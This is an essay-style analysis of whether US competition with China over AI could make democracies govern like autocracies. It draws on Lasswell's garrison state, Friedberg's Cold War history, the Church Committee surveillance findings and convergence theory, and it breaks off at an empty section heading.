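# Convergence of Democracies and Autocracies under AI Competition

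## What would it mean for democracies and autocracies to converge?

Convergence would mean that democracies, in trying to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals in artificial intelligence, come to govern much as those rivals do. They would use mass surveillance, official secrecy, state direction of industry, and emergency powers, and would routinely leave large decisions to a few officials and company executives.

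Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, stated the worry plainly in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". He wrote that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists the four technologies that troubled him: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, AI-run mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to individuals over years, and an AI strategist he called a "virtual Bismarck". He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, but thought the same tools were legitimate abroad and urged democratic intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside. His position therefore depends on keeping foreign and domestic use separate. Amodei had an interest in the matter,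 since Anthropic held a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million at the time. He also thought the danger from China was real, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him describing the country as "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and as a high-tech surveillance state.

The contest he had in mind is mainly between those two countries. In late 2026 American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI still build the most capable models, but Chinese companies are closing in. Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) describes American policy as at a crossroads as a result. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers also compete on things other than raw capability, partly because they are constrained and partly because Beijing wants them to. Washington's main lever is chips. The best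 AI chip that China may buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier product of the American firm Nvidia, and in November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from renting better ones in overseas data centres. "Whoever wins with AI wins," President Donald Trump told reporters in September. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported the remark alongside analysts' doubts about deep cooperation. The two governments do talk, however. At a Washington summit that month they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthrough. Before Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed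 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Instruments of rule and constraints on rulers

A state's regime type is how it chooses, limits and removes its rulers. In a democracy, rulers can lose office in a contested election, and between elections the courts, the legislature and the press can constrain them. In an autocracy, nobody outside the ruling group can reliably remove or constrain the rulers. Researchers who grade regimes each year use finer categories, but these two are enough to state the problem. Regime convergence is a narrowing of the differences between democracies and autocracies, whether one side changes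 or both do, and even if they remain far apart.

After the Cold War, convergence referred to the optimistic expectation that trade and prosperity would turn China and Russia into liberal democracies. In *Capitalist Disruptions and the Democratic Retreat*, Ozturk (2025) dates the collapse of that expectation to the years after the 2008 financial crisis and proposes the term "reverse convergence" for what followed, in which liberal states take on features of illiberal rule while illiberal states absorb markets and digital technology but keep their political systems. This two-way definition is useful, but Ozturk lists algorithmic surveillance and the loss of judicial independence together as illiberal norms, although they are different kinds of thing.

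Instruments of rule, such as surveillance, are the means a government uses to get its way, while constraints on rulers, such as independent courts, can stop or remove a government. The two can change independently. During the Second World War the British government censored letters, directed industry and detained people without trial, yet voters removed Winston Churchill from office in July 1945, although Parliament had postponed the general election for the length of the war. Heavy use of the instruments can also weaken the constraints, because a legislature cannot check a programme it does not know about and a journalist under surveillance soon loses sources. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) warns that AI systems can produce authoritarian outcomes inside democratic institutions without overt repression or breakdown, and that private companies can run those systems. Assessing instruments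 and constraints separately makes it possible to see when that is happening.

Suppose an analyst scores two hypothetical states, a democracy (A) and an autocracy (B), on how heavily they use each of five instruments, from 0 to 10 (heaviest use). The analyst does this before and after some years of rivalry. The scores are illustrative.

| Instrument | A before | A after | B throughout | Gap before | Gap after |
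|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 2 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Secrecy | 2 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| State direction of industry | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Emergency powers | 1 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Concentrated decision-making | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 2.0 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

The average gap falls from 6.2 to 3.8, entirely because A changes. If B also relaxes its direction of industry from 8 to 6, perhaps because private firms turn out to build better models, the gap falls to 3.4. If the constraints are scored separately, with 10 for the strongest, A has 9 and B has 1 both before and after, so that gap stays at 8.

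The two countries have therefore converged a good deal in how they govern, but not at all in whether citizens can remove the government. Reporting only the convergence would alarm readers too much, but leaving it out would hide the fact that people in A now live under more than twice the surveillance they used to. The average gap can also mislead. If A had raised surveillance from 2 to 9 and changed nothing else, the average gap would have dropped only to 4.8, which looks milder than the outcome in the table but would be worse for many citizens.

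### Imitation, threat and shared technology

The table does not show why state A moved. The reason matters because a truce between the rivals would remove some causes and leave others in place. Writers on the subject suggest three causes: imitation of a rival that seems to be winning, a threat that strengthens the executive, and a technology that gives every government the same tools.

People in technology circles have long argued that democracies should imitate China. WIRED's *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* summarises the usual argument, which is that China will pull ahead because it collects data without the limits that liberal democracies impose and can direct resources centrally, so the West must give up privacy to compete. Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, makes a similar argument about controlling AI. He writes that open societies have no institution with the authority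 to impose control on frontier models, the most capable of their time, while the Communist Party is taking control with few qualms. On this view, even people who want AI regulated have a reason to envy Beijing. European Center for Populism Studies' *From the End of History to the End of a Fiction* claims that the United States and Europe have already begun copying China, adopting its "coercive instruments of control" but not its developmental strengths.

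To show that a democracy imitated China, one would want evidence that officials cited Chinese practice when they adopted a measure, that the measure resembles the Chinese one in its details, and that it was adopted after some Chinese success. An essayist's envy of China is weaker evidence, because essayists do not make policy. It would count against imitation if the measure had domestic origins that predate the rivalry, or if a democracy responded to Chinese success by tightening its privacy laws. Some writers also reject the premise that China's system can succeed. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues that no industrial revolution has ever emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism, and that a party which controls courts, banks and private firms lacks the institutions such a revolution needs. That may be right, but democracies could still imitate China,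 because governments copy what they believe is working, even when they are mistaken.

A democracy under threat can come to resemble its rival without copying it. Frightened legislators vote for new powers, judges defer to the executive on security, and officials classify more. The extreme case is the political scientist Harold Lasswell's garrison state, in which specialists on violence rule a society organised for permanent danger. American politicians of both parties already talk about AI competition as a threat of this kind. Elgan (2026), in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, quotes Bessent, a Republican appointee ("There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this"), and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, who said that the country's prosperity and safety rest on winning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) explains that once AI leadership and national security are treated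 as the same thing, policy choices with several legitimate answers turn into yes-or-no questions of survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that a race also leaves less time and transparency for political oversight.

Alarm about China is still poor evidence of a stronger executive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* complains that talk of survival defeats regulation, and a government that regulates its AI companies less is, in that one respect, moving away from state B. Some of the alarm also comes from companies with a commercial interest in raising it. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI invoked China to press for more Pentagon spending on AI, and the department's budget request for it rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Rivalry and ordinary salesmanship both contributed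 to that increase.

Better evidence would be powers that grow soon after a scare about the rival, that officials justify by citing the rival, and that lapse when relations improve. The summits of autumn 2026 might have been a small test of the last point, but Washington tightened its chip rules in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, so the pressure may not have eased. The threat explanation would be hard to defend if executives gained just as much power in democracies with no stake in the contest, or if courts and legislatures regularly refused what a frightened executive asked for.

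Shared technology can make democracies and autocracies more alike even if neither envies or fears the other. This idea descends from convergence theory, the Cold War claim that capitalist and communist industrial societies were growing alike. AI makes it cheaper for any government that buys it to watch and sort people, and Carnegie Endowment (2019) observed that even governments with strong traditions of the rule of law are tempted to use it this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme outcome in which autocracies become more stable and powerful and liberal democracies could turn authoritarian.

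However, a technology that moves every state equally produces no convergence. If surveillance rises from 2 to 4 in a democracy and from 7 to 9 in an autocracy, both populations are worse off, but the gap is still 5. The gap narrows only if surveillance rises more in the democracy, which is likely when the autocracy is already near the top of the scale.

If shared technology is the cause, countries outside the race should change about as much as those in it, and the changes should follow the price and availability of the tools. Evidence that the same tool has opposite effects in different states would count against this explanation. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) reports findings by the economist Martin Beraja on countries that import surveillance AI. Mature democracies did not erode after buying it, even from China, while weak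 democracies did backslide, whether the seller was Chinese or American. The technology explanation therefore fits countries with weak institutions well and those with strong institutions badly. However, a government that already means to weaken its opponents has more reason to buy surveillance tools, which may explain part of the pattern. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* also emphasizes institutional capacity, civil society and the way a state adopts the technology, and it questions whether autocracies simply benefit from AI.

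### Backsliding with causes at home

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by elected governments. It closes the gap in constraints, which stayed at 8 in the example, so it is more serious than anything in the table. Its seriousness does not make it evidence about AI rivalry. Poland and Hungary are among the countries that Ozturk lists as having adopted illiberal norms, and neither is racing China to build frontier models. He attributes the backsliding to the crisis of corporate capitalism. In his account, deregulation and lost industries left many people feeling abandoned, the 2008 crash discredited the elites in charge, and populist leaders turned the anger on courts and the media. Parts of that account are open to doubt, but if it is even roughly right, the damage would have happened without any contest over AI and should not be counted as convergence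 under rivalry.

Researchers need to estimate how much of the change would not have happened without the rivalry. Nobody can observe a world without it, but comparing states helps. Suppose surveillance in state A rises from 2 to 5, while in similar democracies outside the race it rises from 2 to 4. Rivalry then plausibly explains one of A's three points, and cheap technology or domestic politics the other two. Causes are harder to separate in real cases. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's model Claude reaches classified American networks through partners including Palantir, and that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses Palantir to track down migrants. Competition with China helps to pay for companies like Palantir, while the effort to find migrants comes from American domestic politics. A leader who is already backsliding can also cite China to justify powers he wanted anyway. In that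 case, the programme's dates and targets are better evidence of its cause than the official justification.

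## Why did Cold War America not become a garrison state?

The United States has already spent more than four decades competing with a powerful autocracy, and many Americans expected the contest to change their government. Hogan (1998) writes in *A Cross of Iron* that both sides in the congressional debates over the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Western Europe, feared that bad policy could put the country on a "slippery slope to a garrison state". The country built an enormous peacetime military but kept its elections and its private economy. It also spied on its own citizens for decades, mostly in secret.

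### Lasswell's garrison state

In *The Garrison State*, published in January 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, Lasswell considered what military rule would look like in a modern industrial country. The leading figure in the societies he knew was the businessman, a "specialist on bargaining". He thought the soldier, a "specialist on violence", was taking the businessman's place, in some countries after a period of rule by party propagandists or officials. Soldiers had run states before, but never one with modern industry. Lasswell expected the new rulers to have many of the skills of civilian managers, because an officer cannot judge fighting strength without understanding factories, personnel and public relations.

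Lasswell expected the rule of those who direct the fighting to reach everyone because of air war. Bombers put people at home in as much danger as the troops, and sometimes in more, which he called the "socialization of danger". Once the whole population is a target, he reasoned, the nation becomes a single technical enterprise, and those who direct the fighting have to concern themselves with almost everything else.

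Such rulers would worry constantly about morale, because a few unwilling workers can wreck an assembly line. They would rely on propaganda and narrow the gaps between incomes. They would also stop calling anyone unemployed and give everyone a duty to work. Anyone who refused would have to "obey or die". Compulsory labour gangs, made up mainly of unskilled workers and suspected opponents, would frighten everyone else into obeying. War scares would persuade people to go without consumer goods. Since these scares eventually stop working if war never comes, Lasswell thought the rulers would at some point want real bloodshed, although senior officers with comfortable incomes might prefer parades to war.

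In Lasswell's garrison state, plebiscites would replace elections, so voting would only display unanimity instead of letting opinions form and compete. There would be one legal party or none, and any assembly would meet briefly each year to approve what the leaders had already decided. The rulers would still talk about democracy, but they would practice only what Lasswell called "mystic democracy", in which a few people hold power and speak in the name of all. He distinguished this from "instrumental democracy", in which many people share authority and actual control.

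Lasswell called the garrison state a "developmental construct", an imagined future, based on evidence about the past, that a researcher weighs against other possible futures. He said it was "no dogmatic forecast". He meant it to help scholars decide what to study first, and he thought that if the danger was probable, those who valued democracy should study it soon. He left open whether Japan, Germany, Russia or the United States would become a garrison state first, and he asked which democratic values people could save if it came. The survival of American elections therefore does not refute him, but it still needs to be explained.

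In Lasswell's later version of the idea, as summarised by Fitch (1985) in *The Garrison State in America*, a garrison state would keep many of the external forms of democracy while effective power passed to an elite of military officers and militarized civilians. *How Has War Shaped American Democracy?* (Crawford and Evangelista, 2025) quotes his later reasoning that "to militarize is to governmentalize", and also to centralize, which strengthens the executive at the expense of courts and legislatures.

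The revision made the idea more realistic but harder to test. An observer could test the 1941 version by checking whether a country still held competitive elections. Elections are weak evidence under the revised version, so the observer has to find out whether anyone can still refuse the military what it asks for.

### Friedberg's explanation

The political scientist Aaron Friedberg addressed this question in a 1992 article, "Why Didn't the United States Become a Garrison State?", and then in a book. *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Friedberg 2000) covers the years from 1945 to about 1961, when the main institutions of the Cold War took shape. It examines five tasks: raising money, raising troops, making arms, doing military research and supporting the industries that defence depends on. For each task, Friedberg asks which other policies had serious backing and why they lost. He argues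 that the main alternatives would all have needed a stronger and more intrusive state.

The historian Victor Davis Hanson reports many of the book's figures in *Fortress America*, in the Washington Examiner. Petersen's MIT lecture notes, *Civil-Military Relations* (2003), cover the 1992 article, including the proposal to give all young men military training and the programme to disperse industry to make it less exposed to attack. A review in the Claremont Review of Books lists other measures that a more powerful state might have adopted. The table combines the three accounts.

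| Task | What a stronger state might have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Raised taxes much further | Defence mostly took under 10% of gross national product in the 1950s and 1960s, and taxes fell as often as they rose |
| Troops | Trained all young men | The share of eligible men drafted fell from 6% in 1953 to under 0.5% by 1960 |
| Arms | Built them in government arsenals and navy yards | Private firms supplied a larger share than ever before |
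| Research | Centralised it in public hands | Universities and private laboratories competed for contracts |
| Supporting industries | Planned them, protected them with tariffs and dispersed them | High tariffs were rare, and local resistance defeated the large dispersal plans |

The Claremont reviewer writes that if the measures in the middle column had prevailed, American defence and economic policy would have grown more like the Soviet Union's. Friedberg's book is therefore about a convergence that mostly did not happen.

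Friedberg gives three reasons why America did not become a garrison state. First, American institutions divide power, above all between the president and Congress, so people who wanted a stronger central state had to win in several places, while their opponents needed to win in only one. Second, organised interests stood to lose, including companies that wanted arms contracts and towns that wanted to keep their factories. Third, Americans distrusted central government on ideological grounds, which gave an advantage to anyone who could label a proposal "statist". The New Republic describes defence planners reorganising the military along business lines partly to escape the charge that planned defence spending was state socialism. In 1949 a government commission said that better budgeting could "make the difference between democracy and totalitarianism."

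Friedberg insists that many officials meant what they said about limited government. In most countries national leaders try to build up the state, but in the United States some of the highest officials resisted doing so. Hanson's review supports him. Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy all cut military requests for new weapons, often against fierce opposition in Congress, and members of Eisenhower's administration kept turning down plans for government control of industry. This complicates the explanation that Congress restrained a power-hungry executive, because the president was often the one restraining weapons spending.

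Some of the figures make the argument look stronger than it is. The Korean War pushed defence above 13% of national product for a time. The fall in the draft is measured from 1953, the last year of that war, so it partly reflects the end of the fighting, and draft calls rose again for Vietnam. Friedberg himself treats the 1960s as a period when the restraints grew too weak. The line between public and private was also blurred. Hanson notes that critics could ask how private a firm is when it lives on government research contracts and employs retired officers to sell its products. According to Petersen's notes on the 1992 article, America was a "contract state", one that hires companies to do what a garrison state would do itself. The two still differ because a company under contract, unlike a government arsenal, can lose money, go to court or find other customers.

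Friedberg writes that many southern Democrats who wanted a weaker federal government were racists, and that some Republicans who wanted a smaller defence budget were isolationists. He thinks the results might have been catastrophic if the most determined of these opponents of government had won. He is writing about American military power, but their victory could also have harmed democracy at home. Crawford and Evangelista report the political scientist Robert Lieberman's finding that federal military force helped to enforce civil rights after the Second World War. Black Americans in the South needed a central government strong enough to overrule their states, so limiting federal power sometimes conflicted with protecting democracy.

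### The national security state and its files

Michael Hogan's history of much of the same period is far less cheerful. He describes how the country built its first peacetime national security state. In a passage that the Claremont reviewer quotes, he lists the harms: less money for housing and education, military influence in civilian affairs, "an increasingly imperial presidency", budget deficits, and higher taxes than most people wanted. Yet he concludes that democratic values and civilian control kept the country from becoming a total garrison state.

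Hogan and Friedberg disagree more about what to compare 1950s America with than about what happened. Hogan compares it with the country before the war, while Friedberg compares it with what influential people at the time thought necessary for survival. Friedberg accepts that the American state was bigger and stronger in 1950 than in 1930, and calls the darker account "not so much wrong as it is incomplete and disproportionate." If a government's use of some instrument rises from 2 to 5 on a ten-point scale when its planners wanted 8, Hogan is writing about the three-point rise and Friedberg about the further three points the planners did not get. Anyone asking whether a democracy moved towards its rival needs Hogan's comparison first, and Friedberg's then helps to explain why the movement stopped.

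A more serious objection to Friedberg concerns what he chose to measure. He says that his main subject is not the effect of mobilization on American politics, law or culture. His account covers taxes, soldiers and weapons plants but largely leaves out the loyalty investigations and the secret files. In March 1947, nine days after asking Congress for aid to resist communism in Greece and Turkey, Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees. Accused employees often could not learn who had informed on them. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was not the only cause. In November 1946, just after Republicans who accused his party of being soft on communism had won control of Congress, Truman had set up the commission that designed the programme.

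The secret programmes were larger. The Senate's Church Committee investigated them and published these figures in *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) headquarters alone had opened more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. Between 1953 and 1973 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters and built an index of about 1.5 million names from them. From 1947 to 1975 the National Security Agency and its predecessors obtained millions of private telegrams under a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies. At one point the FBI had a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency.

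Many of the targets had no connection with Moscow. The FBI investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, the country's leading civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years in search of communist ties, although a report in the first year found that it tended to avoid communists. When one field office concluded that an adviser to Martin Luther King was not a communist sympathiser, headquarters told it to keep investigating because there was no substantial evidence that he was anti-communist. Agents tried to break up marriages with anonymous letters and to get people thrown out of their professions. The FBI's covert campaigns against domestic groups, known as COINTELPRO, included attempts to stop people from speaking. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* records that the bureau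 ignored legal restrictions. The committee called some of the government's tactics "occasionally reminiscent of the tactics of totalitarian regimes."

These operations come close to Lasswell's revised version, in which the outward forms of democracy survive while officials escape control. The committee found that checks and balances had not worked. Congress seldom asked what the agencies did with their money, most of the cases never reached a court, and judges were reluctant to deal with those that did. The committee also contrasted these operations with earlier abuses, such as the detention of 120,000 Japanese Americans during the Second World War, which the government had carried out mostly in the open. The victims of those abuses knew what was happening and could challenge it, whereas a person whose career ended because of a secret letter might never suspect the government.

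The restraints Friedberg describes probably failed to prevent secret surveillance because it placed so few burdens on the public. A tax rise or a draft notice reaches millions of voters, and a plan to move factories gives whole towns a reason to complain. Opening letters costs little, takes nothing visible from anyone and threatens no industry, and in the telegram programme private companies were the government's partners. Distrust of central government was strong in the 1950s, but people could not object to programmes they had never heard of.

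The Cold War does not explain all of this spying. The FBI began its own mail opening in 1940, and Franklin Roosevelt had asked the bureau to file the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defence policy. Lyndon Johnson used the bureau to check on his critics and on his election opponent's staff, more for political advantage than to counter the Soviet Union. But the rivalry provided a justification that was very hard to disprove, as the civil rights investigations show, and helped keep the programmes going for decades.

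A committee of elected senators eventually exposed the programmes, and reforms followed. Nothing comparable could have happened in the Soviet Union at the time. The constraints on American rulers had weakened but not disappeared. However, the correction came almost three decades after the telegram arrangement began, and it was not necessarily permanent. Evangelista (2025), in *It Can Happen Here*, draws on research arguing that the first Trump administration benefited from executive and intelligence powers that earlier presidents had accumulated. If he is right, a study that ends in 1961 will miss some of the harm.

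During the Cold War, J. Samuel Fitch tried to measure the danger of a garrison state. He assumed that one needs a clear enemy and a public that expects violence, but that these alone are not sufficient. He analysed opinion surveys and the language of State of the Union messages from 1946 onwards, and concluded that the country had been in a new cold war since 1977, with a strong sense of threat, frequent references to aggression and heavy emphasis on the Soviet enemy. He thought this cold war might be more dangerous than the first, because Americans no longer agreed about foreign policy after Vietnam, so leaders might be more tempted to impose some form of garrison state.

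No such attempt followed, and the Cold War ended within a few years. This outcome does not contradict Fitch, who called his conditions insufficient, but it does suggest that alarmed speeches are a poor guide to how much power a government is gaining. In the period he studied, for example, much of the worst domestic spying took place in the 1960s and early 1970s, before the surge in alarm he detected, and presidents did not describe it in their annual messages.

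### Geography and nuclear weapons

Perhaps the United States stayed free because weak neighbours and two oceans kept it safe, and its ideas and institutions had little to do with the outcome. Friedberg agrees that geography allowed the country to do without a strong central state for its first 150 years, but he argues that this protection ended with the Second World War. Domin, a political scientist who reviewed the book, also thinks geography explains the early period and distrust of the state explains the Cold War. Yet even after Soviet missiles could reach American cities, distance still prevented the Soviet army from invading overland. Petersen asks in notes whether the United States would have been the same "if the USSR were in Canada's place", and it is hard to believe that it would.

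America's distance from danger also depended partly on policy. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* describes how Americans who favoured entering the world wars argued that staying out could create a garrison state, because if Germany conquered Europe, the United States would have to arm itself permanently and alone. By this reasoning, alliances and troops abroad kept the danger far away and made a freer society possible at home.

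Nuclear weapons are a stronger rival explanation. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that they let the United States build "the world's most formidable military force even with a weak government." A country that can deter an attack with nuclear-armed bombers and missiles does not need to draft every young man or direct every factory. Friedberg himself gave ideology and the choice of nuclear deterrence as his two main reasons in the 1992 article, according to Crawford and Evangelista's summary.

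His book argues that nuclear weapons did not dictate the strategy. Some American planners, with influential supporters, wanted to prepare for a long war even in the nuclear age, through universal military training and dispersed industry. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, yet it prepared for a massive, protracted war. Under Eisenhower, Washington chose to rely on nuclear retaliation and plan for a short war, largely because this was cheaper and demanded less of society. On this view, distrust of the state helped lead Washington to choose the strategy that made a smaller state possible.

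The reply is convincing up to a point. The Soviet comparison is weaker evidence than Friedberg suggests, because the Soviet Union was already a dictatorship and had recently survived a devastating invasion, and either fact could help explain its different choice. Domestic politics made American restraint likely, but however much Americans disliked taxes, the cheap strategy would not have been available without nuclear weapons.

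Evidence from other countries also counts against an explanation based only on American traditions. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* compares many states over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and finds that, after 1945, democracies with strong allies responded to military pressure by lowering taxes in the short term and shifting spending towards social programmes. Those countries did not share the American founding. However, many of them could rely on the United States for protection, while the United States had no stronger ally to rely on, so Friedberg's account may still be needed to explain the American case.

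### Which restraints would work on AI?

Most of the restraints that Friedberg describes worked because a military build-up depended on citizens' taxes and military service. Competition over AI depends less on either. Private investors pay much of the cost of the leading models, so a government can use them without first asking voters for higher taxes, and it does not need a draft. It may even need fewer people than before for work such as surveillance, since the CIA took twenty years to open a quarter of a million letters and current language models could read that many in a day.

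Private ownership of the technology makes state-run AI production less likely, which seems to favour Friedberg's side, but it does not limit what the government does with the product. Americans who distrust central government have good reason to oppose nationalising an AI company, but less obvious reason to object when an agency buys a surveillance service from one. Many of them also oppose regulating the companies. Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the only constraints on the present AI races, between companies and between superpowers, are financial and physical. That is somewhat overstated, because Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips, but those restrictions target the rival superpower and do little to restrain Washington itself.

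Companies' interests may be a stronger restraint now than they were during the Cold War. A missile maker had few buyers besides the government, while a frontier AI company has millions of other customers and employees who can easily find work elsewhere. It can therefore more easily refuse some uses of its models, although a refusal achieves little if a competitor accepts the same work. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* suggests that governments may not tolerate such independence, arguing that they are beginning to capture the firms whose technology they consider critical instead of merely regulating them.

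A company that refused would then need Congress or the courts to protect it from retaliation, so divided institutions become the most important of Friedberg's restraints. In the Cold War they worked best on public questions such as universal military training, where the people affected knew what the government wanted and could organise against it. A dispute over a public contract resembles those cases, but the classified use of an AI model is closer to the telegram programme, in which the companies cooperated and Congress did not step in for 28 years.

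## Why did the predicted merger of capitalism and communism not happen?

Lasswell thought that fear of war would make free countries resemble garrisons. During the Cold War, more optimistic writers expected modern industry to make the two sides alike, whether or not they feared each other. The Soviet Union would grow freer, the West would plan more of its economy, and the two would meet in the middle. Time's *Convergence*, an essay from about 1970, placed the meeting point "somewhere on the outskirts of Belgrade", the capital of Yugoslavia, a communist country that had allowed some capitalism.

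In *Shestidesyatniki Economics, the Idea of Convergence, and Perestroika*, Zweynert distinguishes two versions of this convergence theory. The economic version was a forecast that technology and large organisations would impose similar institutions everywhere. The normative version was a hope that people could build something better than either system and avoid a war between them. Several writers moved between the two, which made the theory more attractive but harder to test.

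### From factories to institutions

The labour economist Clark Kerr and three colleagues argued in their 1960 book *Industrialism and Industrial Man* that every country that industrialises needs similar skills, factories and workplace rules, whatever its rulers believe. They expected the result to be a mixture of state control and independent groups.

In *Political Power*, the political scientists Brzezinski and Huntington (1964) set out three common arguments for convergence before criticising them. The first is that people who do the same jobs in Sverdlovsk and Detroit come to live and think alike, and in time want similar political institutions. The second is that a complex economy depends on engineers, scientists and managers who cannot work properly unless the party leaves them alone, and as such groups multiply, the party has to mediate between them instead of giving orders. The third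 is that industry makes people well off, so a party that justified its monopoly of power by the sacrifices needed to industrialise loses that justification. The economic historian Walt Rostow turned the third argument into a law of development. He called communism a "disease of the transition" to which countries are prone while they industrialise, and thought it would probably wither once they reached mass consumption.

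The Dutch economist Tinbergen (1961), in *Do Communist and Free Economies Show a Converging Pattern?*, based his argument on changes that communist and Western governments were already making. *De actualiteit van de convergentietheorie* (Kol, 1990) summarises the four main differences he saw between the systems: the size of the public sector, firms' freedom to decide what to produce, the amount of planning, and the extent to which prices were fixed. Communist governments had at first seen no use for professional management, money or interest, and had tried to be self-sufficient, but they had given up these positions. Western governments had taken on more tasks, restricted competition in some industries, set prices for farm products, and protected their own producers from imports. Most of these changes brought the two systems closer together.

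Tinbergen expected capitalism and communism to keep converging because he thought that some mixture of the two would produce the most welfare. He generally preferred to leave decisions to individuals and firms, since this gives people more freedom and costs less. But he thought some decisions belong at a higher level. Letting each driver choose which side of the road to use would cause chaos, and a country has little reason to stop polluting a river when the damage falls on its neighbours downstream. The best mixture would vary with time and place, so the two systems need not become identical.

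Tinbergen's theory gives a reason why governments ought to converge. To predict that they will, one must also assume that they want the greatest welfare and are free to pursue it. *Sometime the Twain Shall Meet* (2021), a chapter in a biography of Tinbergen, describes his theory as primarily a moral argument, with no basis in economic or sociological theory.

John Kenneth Galbraith, an economist at Harvard, came closer to providing a mechanism in his 1966 BBC lectures, *The New Industrial State*, and in a book of the same name the next year. A modern car or aircraft takes years to develop and ties up a great deal of money and specialised labour before anyone buys it. A company cannot leave the return on such an investment to the market, so it plans. It controls its prices, uses advertising to manage demand, and gets the state to pay for the research or guarantee the sale where the risk is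 too large. Power inside the company passes from the owners to the managers and specialists who understand the work. Soviet production is complex in the same way, so a ministry cannot know enough to run each factory and has to give the managers more freedom. Galbraith therefore expected America to adopt planning and the Soviet Union to adopt independent firms and, according to Time, more intellectual freedom.

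In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, Galbraith wrote that people would look back "in amusement" at the pretence that General Dynamics, North American Aviation and AT&T were private businesses. Two of those three companies depended largely on military orders. Some of what he attributed to technology was therefore an effect of the Cold War, and his evidence would have supported Lasswell's argument nearly as well. *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?* (Skidelsky, 1996) lists other faults that critics found at the time. Galbraith exaggerated the power of the largest companies, assumed a steady trend towards concentration that did not exist, and never explained how the separate plans of many companies add up to a planned economy.

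### Convergence as a route to peace

Pitirim Sorokin, a Russian-born sociologist at Harvard, wrote in 1960 that capitalism and socialism were both "very defective". He hoped an "integral" order would replace them and also produce a better type of person. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was more concerned with survival. His essay on the subject circulated in typescript in the Soviet Union and reached the New York Times in 1968. It described a future in which the two systems converged between 1980 and 2000, with more intellectual freedom and eventually a world government. The authorities removed him from his post as a nuclear adviser.

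Sakharov hoped that convergence would remove the danger that Lasswell expected to cause it. Brzezinski and Huntington thought that this hope explained much of the theory's appeal. They rejected it because China and the Soviet Union were bitterly hostile to each other even though both were communist, and because most European wars had been between similar societies.

### Essen and Detroit

Brzezinski and Huntington's main objection was that similar economies can support very different governments. Essen under the Nazis had factories and technology much like Detroit's, but the Nazis controlled its people in a way that nobody controlled Detroit's. India and China were at similar levels of development in 1964, and no one thought their politics were becoming alike. Within the Soviet bloc, Poland and Hungary were less industrial than East Germany and Czechoslovakia but more moderate, the reverse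 of what the theory implied. If special historical circumstances explained each of these cases, Brzezinski and Huntington argued, history might be decisive for Russia and America too.

They also explained why industry might affect the two countries differently. In the United States, independent businesses, churches and local governments existed before the factories, so new wealth strengthened groups that were already outside the state's control. In the Soviet Union, the party built the industry, and it had destroyed the private owners and independent leaders who might have turned wealth into political demands. They wrote that political systems have their "own staying power" and shape the economy in return.

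Affluence could even help the Communist Party. A richer government would not need the crash campaigns and impossible targets that had made it hated, and it could offer comfort in exchange for obedience. Even real improvements in procedure would not make the government democratic. The Ford Motor Company had become much better organised since Henry Ford ran it as a personal autocracy, but it was still not a democracy. Brzezinski and Huntington also noticed that most theories of convergence really predicted "submergence", because each side expected the other to give up its essential features. Western writers expected some extra planning at home and the disappearance of the Communist Party abroad.

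The critics pointed out that anti-communists had adopted the Marxist belief that economics determines politics. Bertram Wolfe, a historian of Soviet communism, called convergence theory "vulgar Marxism", according to Time.

The objection shows that industry does not guarantee freedom, but industry may still tend to promote it, with exceptions. A handful of pairs is too few to measure how strong that tendency is. Brzezinski and Huntington were also not reliable forecasters, since they concluded that both systems had succeeded and were therefore unlikely to change drastically.

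### The Soviet reception

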